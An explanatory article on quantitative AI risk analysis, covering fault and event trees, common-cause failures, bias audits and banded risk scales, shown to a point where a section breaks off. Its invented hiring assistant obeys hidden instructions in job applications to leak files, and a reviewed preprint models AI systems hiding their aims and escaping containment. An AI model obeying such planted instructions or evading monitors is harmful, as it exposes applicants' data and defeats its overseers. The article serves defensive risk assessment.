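# Probabilistic risk assessment, scenario simulation and bias audits for AI systems

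## What risk analysis asks and what each method measures

Risk analysis is the study of what could go wrong with an activity or system, how likely that is and how much damage it would do. Its numerical form developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers, companies and regulators now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), along with methods from other fields. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks a possible accident into a chain of events, assigns each event a probability and combines the probabilities. Scenario simulation plays out a described situation, with people or software, to see what happens. A bias audit tests whether a system's outcomes or decisions differ between groups of people.

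Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments AI developers made at a summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments of the most advanced systems but leave the method largely open.

An invented example helps distinguish the methods. An employer receives about 5,000 job applications a year and uses an AI hiring assistant that scores each one, opens applicants' files and can send email. The employer wants to know whether the assistant could leak files to an outsider; what it does in an unusual situation, such as when an application contains hidden instructions to it; and whether its scoring puts some group of applicants at a disadvantage.

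### The three questions

Much of the field still works from a definition published in 1981. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? An analyst answers them by writing a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the resulting damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

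R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

One line for the hiring assistant might describe a file sent to a mistyped address. Another might describe an outsider tricking the assistant into sending hundreds of files, which is probably rarer but would be worse.

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk with a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They reject the common shortcut of defining risk as probability times consequence because it can give very different dangers the same value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $1,000 both come to $1,000, but only the first could ruin a small firm. Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that probability times consequence is useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for someone who worries more about the extremes.

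A list of scenarios can include only those somebody has thought of. Critics made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick agreed that they had a point. They proposed adding a category for all unlisted scenarios and giving it its own probability. The operating record helps estimate that probability, because any accident that had already happened would be on the list, so the unlisted ones have not occurred during that time. Years of operation across many reactors make the record informative, but a few months without an accident give little reason to set the probability low for an AI system whose supplier keeps changing the underlying model.

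Answering all three questions does not show whether a risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept one only for the benefits that come with it and only if they cannot get the same benefits more safely. Risk management standards therefore separate analysing a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws a sequence from those standards in which an organisation plans, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates whether they are acceptable and then reduces those that are not.

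### Hazard, harm and risk

Risk analysts distinguish "hazard" from "risk", though the two words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. A hazard is a property or situation that could lead to harm, such as a dangerous capability. Harm is the resulting damage, such as deaths, lost money or people being wrongly rejected. Risk combines what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

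Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean as an example of a hazard to anyone who crosses it. A passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a much smaller risk than someone in a rowboat because the ship is a safeguard. More safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't. The hiring assistant's access to files, combined with its ability to send email, is a hazard. Requiring a recruiter to approve every outgoing message would lower the risk while leaving the access in place.

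It also matters whose harm the analysis counts. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. An employer that followed only ISO 31000 could assess its own exposure to lawsuits and overlook harm to applicants. Safety specialists have also been widening the range of harms they consider, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a field concerned with physical, environmental and, increasingly, some psychological harm. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition from risk science that covers damage to anything people value, which clearly includes an unfair rejection.

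A capability test can identify a hazard, but it does not measure risk. It gives an AI model a set of tasks, such as finding security flaws in software, and reports how many the model completes. The score does not show how many criminals would use the model for that purpose, which targets they would choose, how well those targets could defend themselves or how much harm a successful attack would cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output must be in units of likelihood and harm.

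Capability scores are still useful, because a scenario becomes much less likely if the model cannot perform a step that the scenario depends on. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that a low score can understate the hazard, since evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users will have. Developers' own safety rules still rely heavily on capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, these rules typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

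### Numbers, bands and words

An analyst can express the same danger in three forms. The figures here are invented and show only the form.

- **Quantitative:** "The probability that the assistant sends an applicant's file to an outsider within a year is 3%, and the damage would be about $200,000."
- **Semi-quantitative:** "The yearly probability of a leak falls in band 2 (1% to 10%) and the damage in band 3 ($100,000 to $1 million)."
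- **Qualitative:** "A leak is unlikely but would be serious."

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act, calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of harm and lets the developer choose any of these forms. Its labels differ slightly from those above, because it counts a grid of percentage ranges and euro ranges as quantitative. Touzet and colleagues use "semi-quantitative" for any method that attaches numbers to otherwise qualitative ratings. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Because the labels vary, anyone comparing two assessments needs to check how each defines its bands.

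Definitions matter even more when the result is only a rating, since one assessor's "moderate" may be another's "severe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, used a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and defined each level for several kinds of harm, including physical harm and economic loss. Two experts who both answer "4" therefore mean at least roughly the same thing.

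Paté-Cornell is sceptical of purely verbal results. They often mix facts with the preferences of the people who supply them, give no rational basis for comparing risks, and tend to miss dependencies, such as a single cause that disables two safeguards at once. Paté-Cornell accepts them where the right action is obvious or an emergency leaves no time for anything else. Numerical results can also mislead, because "3%" looks equally exact whether it comes from ten years of records or from a guess.

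### Chance and ignorance

How useful a probability is depends on the kind of uncertainty behind it. Aleatory uncertainty is due to chance and remains even when the analyst understands the process perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, and further evidence can reduce it.

Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is balanced, each face has a probability of one in six, and the next throw is uncertain only because of chance. If the die may be loaded and nobody has checked, the probabilities themselves are unknown. A few hundred throws would remove most of that ignorance, but the next throw would still be just as random. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that more data can improve the estimate of a distribution but does not reduce the variability.

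Wilson and colleagues apply the distinction to hiring. A tool's results vary by chance from one batch of applicants to the next, and this variation affects the risk even when the average stays the same. They illustrate this with a common American standard, under which a result is unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. In their example, two tools both average 85%, but the one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall below the threshold. Their example of ignorance is the threshold itself, which rests on legal precedent and tradition, with no evidence that 80% marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Research may not be able to settle the right threshold, because where unfairness begins is partly a question of values.

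Whether an uncertainty counts as chance depends on the model the analyst is using. A coin toss normally counts as chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than by guessing, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes. Similarly, the employer might attribute the assistant's occasional odd scores to randomness until an engineer notices that they all come from CVs laid out in two columns.

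Uncertainty about advanced AI comes mainly from a lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons: the historical record is short, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and even developers cannot fully explain systems whose inner workings emerged from training rather than design.

Kaplan and Garrick explain what a probability can mean for an event with no track record. They define a frequency as the measurable result of repeated trials and a probability as a degree of belief. To set the scale for belief, they imagine a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving any event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a number of 632 or lower. On this reading, a shortage of data is a reason to use probabilities.

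To show how weak the basis for a probability estimate is, Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a range, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and judging whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly cautions that its percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

### What goes into each method and what comes out

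PRA estimates how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The analyst starts with the outcomes to avoid and the disturbances that could lead to them if nothing intervened, then works out which safeguards would have to fail, usually with diagrams called event trees and fault trees. The probabilities come from operating records, tests, similar systems elsewhere and expert judgment. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Apostolakis lists the results: the probabilities of the various consequences, the sequences of events most likely to cause them, and the components that matter most to the risk. Knowing which components matter most often has the most practical value, because it shows where to spend money on safety. For the employer, PRA is the natural way to analyze the leak of files.

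Scenario simulation tests what people or systems do in a particular situation. It requires a description of the situation, participants or a software environment, and a standard for judging the response, and it produces a record of behaviour. In a tabletop exercise, where people play roles and a facilitator feeds them events, that record might show that nobody knew who had the authority to switch the assistant off. When software runs the same situation hundreds of times, the record also yields a frequency, such as how often the assistant obeyed instructions hidden in an application. Neither version measures how often such applications will arrive, so a simulation can supply only one step of a risk estimate. It suits the employer's worry about unusual situations. The European Commission's chapter treats scenarios and simulations separately. Developers write scenarios for each risk they identify,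 and simulations appear among the methods for testing a model.

A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups differently. One version uses the system's past decisions and each person's group to compare results across groups, often as a ratio of selection rates. Another feeds the system pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. Both measure the size of a difference, which often doesn't fully answer Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Wilson and colleagues examined 21 metrics commonly used to judge the fairness of hiring tools and found only one that could quantify probabilistic uncertainty. In 75% of cases, researchers reported their results without any estimate of variability. Without that estimate, a result shows how large a gap is but not how much of it could be due to chance.

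The methods also differ in when the harm happens. A bias audit usually measures harm that is already occurring, spread across many decisions. The hiring assistant makes about 5,000 decisions a year, so evidence accumulates quickly, even if no single rejection looks suspicious. PRA estimates the probability of events that may never have happened. If the employer has no leak on record, the analyst has to estimate the probability of one from the separate steps that would lead to it. An employer can also run a bias audit on old or constructed applications before it starts using the assistant, and so find a difference in scores before anyone loses an interview because of it.

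## Fault trees and event trees, from nuclear reactors to AI

A probabilistic risk assessment uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a first event, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that cause it. The National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) describes how analysts combine them, using event trees to trace where each first event could lead and fault trees to work out how each safeguard along the way could fail.

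### Following the leak forward

The employer in the hiring example wants to know how often the assistant will send applicants' files to an outsider. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 applications a year carry hidden instructions to do this, and that the assistant obeys them with probability 0.05. A filter then checks outgoing email and misses the leak with probability 0.1. A human reviewer checks whatever the filter lets through and misses the leak with probability 0.5.

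Each safeguard adds a fork to the event tree. To find how often a path occurs, the analyst multiplies along it, using the rule for two events that both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) P(B|A)

Here P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. The 20 applications produce 20 × 0.05 = 1 obeyed instruction a year. The filter lets through a tenth of those, and the reviewer misses half of the ones that get through, which leaves 0.05 leaks a year, or one every 20 years on average.

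The 0.1 has to be the filter's miss rate in the cases where the assistant has already obeyed. If the filter runs on the same AI model as the assistant, a text that fools one will often fool the other, and the filter might miss 0.6 of those cases. The estimate would then be 20 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 leaks a year, six times the earlier figure.

| What happens to the 20 applications | Cases per year, filter misses 0.1 | Cases per year, filter misses 0.6 |
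|---|---|---|
| Assistant ignores the instructions | 19 | 19 |
| Filter stops the email | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer stops the email | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| File reaches the outsider | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Testing the filter alone might not reveal the problem. If the employer shows it the emails that all 20 applications ask for and it misses two, its miss rate is 10%, as the supplier promised. But the misses could be concentrated on the texts that also fool the assistant. If the filter misses an average of 0.6 emails for the one application that fools the assistant and 1.4 across the other 19, the total is still two.

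### Working back from the leak

A fault tree for the same system has "an outsider receives an applicant's file" at the top. Below it are gates that connect causes to effects. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens, while an OR gate needs just one of the things below it. In this example, an OR gate joins three routes to the leak:

- The assistant obeys hidden instructions AND the filter misses the email AND the reviewer misses it.
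- The assistant mistypes an address AND the reviewer misses it, since the filter does not check addresses.
- A thief steals the password to the assistant's mailbox.

Each route is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. Preventing any one of those failures closes the route. The list is useful even before anyone has estimated probabilities, because it shows that a stolen password alone is enough to cause a leak and that two of the three routes depend on the reviewer. Touzet and colleagues suggest that analysts of AI risks prioritize minimal cut sets when deciding what to quantify and fix. Real systems have far longer lists. *R&D Roadmap to Enhance Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools* (Miller, Hess and Smith, 2020) describes reactor models with millions of cut sets, and fire models that can take several days to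 produce a satisfactory result.

For an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the yearly probability of a leak is 0.05 through hidden instructions and 0.02 through a stolen password, and the two are independent, the total is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.069. Miller and colleagues explain that most reactor models drop the last term, the probability of both events, because it is tiny when failures have probabilities of 1% or less, as they typically do in these models. AI safeguards can fail too often for this shortcut to work. If the filter misses an email with probability 0.6 and the reviewer with probability 0.5, the shortcut gives an impossible probability of 1.1 that at least one of them misses it.

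### Failures with a common cause

The shared model in the hiring example creates a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the example of two pumps that both fail because of the same maintenance mistake. A spare pump protects against random breakdowns but does little against a mistake made on both pumps. In 1975 a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety.

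Leaving out common causes, which disable every backup at once, can make an estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts a dispute in which General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was less than one in 400 trillion. A consultant to the government's safety advisers put the failure rate of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000. The consultant had allowed for common causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect shared by all the relays. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

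Buying the filter from another company may not solve the employer's problem, because separately built programs can still fail on the same inputs. Software engineers tried a similar idea long before modern AI. They had separate teams write the same program, ran all the versions and went with the majority. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers at two universities, and the resulting programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, running 48 AI-written programs on a million random test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 115. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and switching to a different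 model doesn't remove that difficulty.

The backups still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, a smaller improvement than the multiplication rule predicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger test by Nogueira and colleagues, in which majority voting among programs from five models delivered less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

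Some combinations of safeguards are less likely to fail together than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture, which is a reason to use different suppliers. But it also found more similar mistakes among the more accurate models, so two of the best models may be less independent than they look. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that pairs of AI checkers tended to miss the same harmful actions, while a rule-based filter and an AI checker failed almost independently. For the employer, a simple rule that blocks attachments to unknown addresses might therefore add more protection than a second AI filter.

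The same question arises for AI safety in general, because developers increasingly rely on several imperfect techniques at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%, and a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be safer than all ten. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for training safe AI against seven ways they could fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the weaknesses are shared. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate the actual probability of joint failure, but it gives a reason to distrust the figure of one in ten billion.

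### The Reactor Safety Study

Without these calculations, the early designers of nuclear reactors chose a set of credible accidents, designed the plant to withstand them and relied on engineering judgment for the rest. Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Nearly 60 experts worked on the project, which examined two reactors in detail. The final report, called the Reactor Safety Study or WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. According to Wellock, its main innovation was to combine event trees and fault trees in one method.

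The 1974 draft put the yearly chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor, a result that surprised even Rasmussen. Nuclear officials had long assumed the chance was about one in a million. The trees also showed that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which experts had worried about most. A small leak can be so troublesome, Bartel explains, because the pressure in the reactor stays high. A large break releases the pressure, and automatic systems can then flood the reactor with water from high-volume pumps. Those pumps are no use at high pressure, so after a small leak the operators have to respond with different equipment.

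The study's public summary drew more attention than its findings about leaks. It compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and natural disasters, and the regulator said in a press release that a nearby resident had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Critics objected that there was no record of meltdowns to compare with the long record of plane crashes. After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

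In 1978, the Lewis group called the combination of fault trees, event trees and adequate data the best tool available for the job. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It cited thin data, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also found that the summary described the report poorly and made the risks look smaller than the study justified.

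In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable, but it supported wider use of PRA. Newspapers wrongly presented the response as a rejection of the whole study. NRC staff could use PRA to compare designs or rank accident sequences where the data allowed. They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.

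Two months later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, but the control panel indicated that it was closed, so the operators turned off pumps that the reactor needed. The study had singled out this combination of a small leak and human error, and the accident revived interest in PRA. Still, the study had only partly predicted what happened. Bartel points out that it had analysed a reactor of a different design and had not identified a sequence in which operators shut off vital pumps because of a misread instrument.

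### Setting numerical goals

The accident also led the regulator to define how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces seven years of drafts and trials that ended in a policy statement in 1986. Under that policy, an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

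Experience cannot confirm numbers this small. Wellock makes that point about an earlier, informal goal of one in ten million for any single type of accident, which would take generations of operation to check. To allow for this problem, the 1986 policy called for analysts to report their uncertainty and kept existing engineering requirements in force, and the goals could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. In 1995 the NRC called for more use of PRA throughout its work, again to supplement the older methods.

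Operators of American reactors now use PRA in daily decisions, such as how long a piece of safety equipment can stay out of service. Miller and colleagues cite an industry study in which the average frequency of serious damage to a reactor's core fell about tenfold over 30 years. Meltdowns are too rare to count, so the figure comes from the plants' own PRA models and is evidence of better plants only to the extent that the models are right.

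### Assumptions that AI breaks

A classical PRA needs a system with separable parts, stable failure rates and a list of possible failures drawn up in advance. It works best when nobody is trying to make the system fail. Reactors never met these conditions perfectly, but AI systems are much further from meeting them.

A fault tree can trace a failed pump to its motor, its power supply or a valve, each of which has a failure record. The tree for the hiring assistant can't break down the event "the assistant obeys" any further. The AI model behind the assistant emerged from training rather than design, so it has no comparable parts with failure records that an analyst could look up. The system around the model is easier to divide, because the employer can test and change the filter, the reviewer and the assistant's permissions separately.

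Failure rates are also less stable for AI systems. The assistant's 0.05 would come from testing one version of a model on one collection of hidden instructions. An update from the supplier or a new style of instruction could halve or double that rate overnight. Reactor operators also revise their failure rates as new test results come in, but the pump they are testing is usually the same.

Listing failures in advance is harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor, and it was hard for reactors. General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster in 1953 and gave up, partly because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure. The Reactor Safety Study did much better. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence, though the group had found at the time that it dealt poorly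 with fires, earthquakes and human error. The study's experts were analyzing a fixed design with known equipment, whereas a general-purpose AI system accepts almost any text and can combine its tools in ways its owner never considered. For example, the fault tree above omits the possibility that the hiring assistant pastes an applicant's details into an interview invitation, where a filter that inspects only attachments would not find them.

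Adversaries are the biggest threat to the accuracy of these calculations. Statistical methods often treat attempts as separate trials with the same chance of success, but Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers who learn from 100 failed deceptive emails how to write the 101st. In the hiring example, if someone found a text that always fooled both the assistant and the filter, a single application containing it would produce an expected 0.5 leaks, ten times the original estimate for a whole year. If the text spread online, the number of attacks and their success rate would rise together, and last year's figures would be of little use for predicting either. Nuclear regulators had a milder version of this problem. In 1980, their advisers listed sabotage among the reasons nobody could confidently demonstrate a very low meltdown frequency.

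### An attempt to calculate the risk of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 applies fault trees and event trees to the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It combines them in a bowtie diagram, with the unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. The left side has six threats, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself or one that hides its real aims. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. For the AI that hides its aims, the starting probability is 0.2 and the barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so this path contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027.

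Adding the six paths gives about 12%. The preprint's Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation 1,000 times, drawing each input at random from its own range. The median result is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

All the inputs are judgments drawn from books, surveys and reports, not failure records, and in many cases the source does not contain the number. The preprint estimates that one barrier, keeping the AI in a sealed computing environment, would fail 60% of the time. The notes for this estimate cite informal role-playing games in which a person pretending to be an AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it, and they describe the range as an inference. The figures for international governance, hardware shutdown devices and several other barriers have similar notes.

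Some of the inputs are also estimates of what the model is meant to calculate. To support its 45% failure rate for techniques that keep AI systems on task, the preprint cites a one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from AI and a similar figure from a survey of experts. Those estimates already reflect judgements about whether the barriers will hold. The preprint later presents its agreement with expert opinion as a point in its favour, but some of that agreement comes from using these estimates as inputs.

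The model also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which repeats the mistake in the hiring example on a larger scale. Training an AI to accept correction and monitoring it for deception could both fail because the AI is good at deceiving people. If the barrier failures on each path overlapped as much as their rates allow, the same addition would give about 38%.

The narrow range around 12.8% is therefore poor evidence of precision. The simulation draws every input separately, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities together to the bottom or top of their ranges shifts the answer to 8.2% or 17.9%, well outside the 90% range.

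The right side of the bowtie contains a plainer error. The preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and concludes that emergency measures would limit the damage if humans lost control. But its formula already multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score is low mainly because humans usually keep control in the model. Without that factor, the central inputs add up to about 14, above the scale's maximum of 10.

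Under the rule the NRC gave its staff in 1979, a model based on so little data could at most be used to compare safeguards. The preprint does rank them, and techniques for keeping AI systems on task were the most influential of the four groups of barriers it tested. Even this result partly reflects how the diagram is drawn, because those techniques appear on three of the six paths and no other tested group appears on more than two.

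## Searching for hazards and rating them in bands

The fault tree for the hiring assistant missed leaks through interview invitations because nobody had thought of them, and the loss-of-control preprint turned rough judgements into a figure of 12.8%. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, an American nonprofit project, designed a framework called PRA for AI to reduce both problems. Assessors search for hazards by working through a long list of a system's features. They then rate each hazard's likelihood and severity in broad bands.

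A team with limited time can study a few dangers closely or many roughly. The designers chose breadth because they would rather have a rough answer about the most important danger than an exact answer about a lesser one.

### Working through a system's features

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* sorts the features, called aspects, into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is expertise, for instance in biology or software, that could enable harm. Affordances are the tools, permissions and surroundings that let the system act. Impact domains are what could be harmed, such as a person's privacy, a public institution or an ecosystem. The categories contain about ten groups and 60 aspects. A quick assessment covers only the groups, while the most thorough ones cover every aspect.

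An assessor of the hiring assistant might begin with "tool accessibility", an affordance. The assessor holds everything else fixed and imagines this aspect at its plausible maximum, where the assistant can open any file on the employer's network and write to any address. That could easily happen if an administrator granted broad permissions to save time. Payroll records would then be at risk too, which an analysis limited to applicants' files would miss. The designers call this step bottleneck analysis because it treats one aspect at a time as the current limit on harm.

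Next the assessor looks for harm caused by the assistant's competence as well as its incompetence. A competent assistant could efficiently follow an outsider's hidden instructions and send every file they request, while an incompetent one could confuse two applicants with the same surname. The assistant might also do both, skilfully carrying out long instructions but failing to detect that they come from an applicant rather than its employer. Accuracy tests mostly catch incompetence, so assessors who rely on them could overlook the harm a system does when it works well.

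The assessor then traces the path between the feature and the harm in both directions. Going forwards, the path runs from hidden instructions in an application to the applicants' loss of privacy, as in the event tree. Going backwards, the assessor might start with a stranger who has learned an applicant's home address and look for anything that could have sent it. One possible source is the interview invitation, an email with the address pasted into it. The fault tree missed this source because it started from a leaked file.

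Some hazards appear only when two aspects combine, so the fuller versions of the assessment include a search through pairs. Ten groups make 45 pairs and 60 aspects make 1,770, so a more detailed search takes much more work.

Assessors can also search for hazards using other lists. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), specialists in policy, safety, security, engineering and law go through every category of the conditions in which a system will operate. For the hiring assistant, those conditions might include the layout of the applications, which could lead someone to test two-column CVs. *The AI risk repository* (2026) presents a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Assessors can check a catalogue like this for dangers they have missed, but it includes only those that someone has already written down. The designers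 of PRA for AI recommend using such catalogues alongside their own list.

Assessors still have to imagine the hazards under each heading, whichever list they use. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges that ready-made categories may narrow assessors' thinking and that the search may miss unforeseen behaviour.

### Turning a scenario into a risk level

Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage and the highest at 500 million deaths. The same scale covers lost jobs, environmental damage, social disruption and conflict between countries, so that assessors can compare very different harms. The designers place a plane crash at level 2, Hurricane Katrina at level 3 and the Second World War at level 5.

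The thresholds for deaths are rounded products of consecutive Fibonacci numbers: 21, 21 × 34 = 714, 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Each level is therefore wider than the one below it. Level 1 runs from 1 death to 20, while level 5 runs from 3.5 million to 500 million, a factor of about 140.

Likelihood has nine levels, numbered 8 down to 0. Level 8 covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and each level from 7 to 1 is ten times less likely than the one above it. Level 1 stops at 1 in 100 million and level 0 covers only odds longer than 1 in a trillion, so a scenario with odds of 1 in a billion has no level.

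A final table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 (1+ deaths) | Severity 2 (20+) | Severity 3 (700+) | Severity 4 (40,000+) | Severity 5 (3.5 million+) | Severity 6 (500 million+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: up to 1 in 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: up to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: up to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: up to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
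| 4: up to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: up to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: up to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: up to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: beyond 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a scenario with several steps, assessors multiply conditional probabilities, as in an event tree:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

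It is better to multiply numerical probabilities for each step and choose a band only at the end. If an assessor knows only that each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a range that covers three likelihood levels.

The designers illustrate each likelihood level with familiar examples, but several are at the wrong level. Seven heads in a row is listed under level 7, but its probability is 1 in 128, which belongs in level 6. Rolling a double six three times in a row is listed under level 6, but its probability is 1 in 46,656, which belongs in level 4. An assessor who relied on the dice example could be wrong by a factor of 100.

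### Rating the hiring assistant's leak

The event tree for the hiring assistant gave an estimate of 0.05 leaks a year if the filter and the assistant failed independently. That is about a 5% chance of at least one leak in a year, or likelihood level 7. If the filter ran on the same model as the assistant, the estimate rose to 0.3 leaks a year, which is about a 26% chance, or level 8. The level also depends on the period. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% even if the failures were independent, which is also level 8.

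Severity is harder to rate. The hypothetical $200,000 in damage from earlier is a fiftieth of the threshold for severity level 1, so strictly the leak has no severity rating. Rounding it up to level 1 gives a risk level of 4, whichever filter the employer uses. That rating would exaggerate the damage 50-fold or more and hide a sixfold difference in how often the leaks happen.

The designers built the scale for harm to society, so an employer could not use it unchanged. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* advises that each axis should cover every outcome considered possible for the system. The employer could keep the likelihood levels but would need lower severity thresholds and a new table to combine likelihood and severity.

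The original scale would suit the assistant's supplier better. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same assistant and filter, and one hidden text works against all of them. At $200,000 each, the damage would total $200 million, the threshold for severity level 2. With a yearly probability between 1% and 10%, the risk level would be 5.

### Keeping the highest estimate

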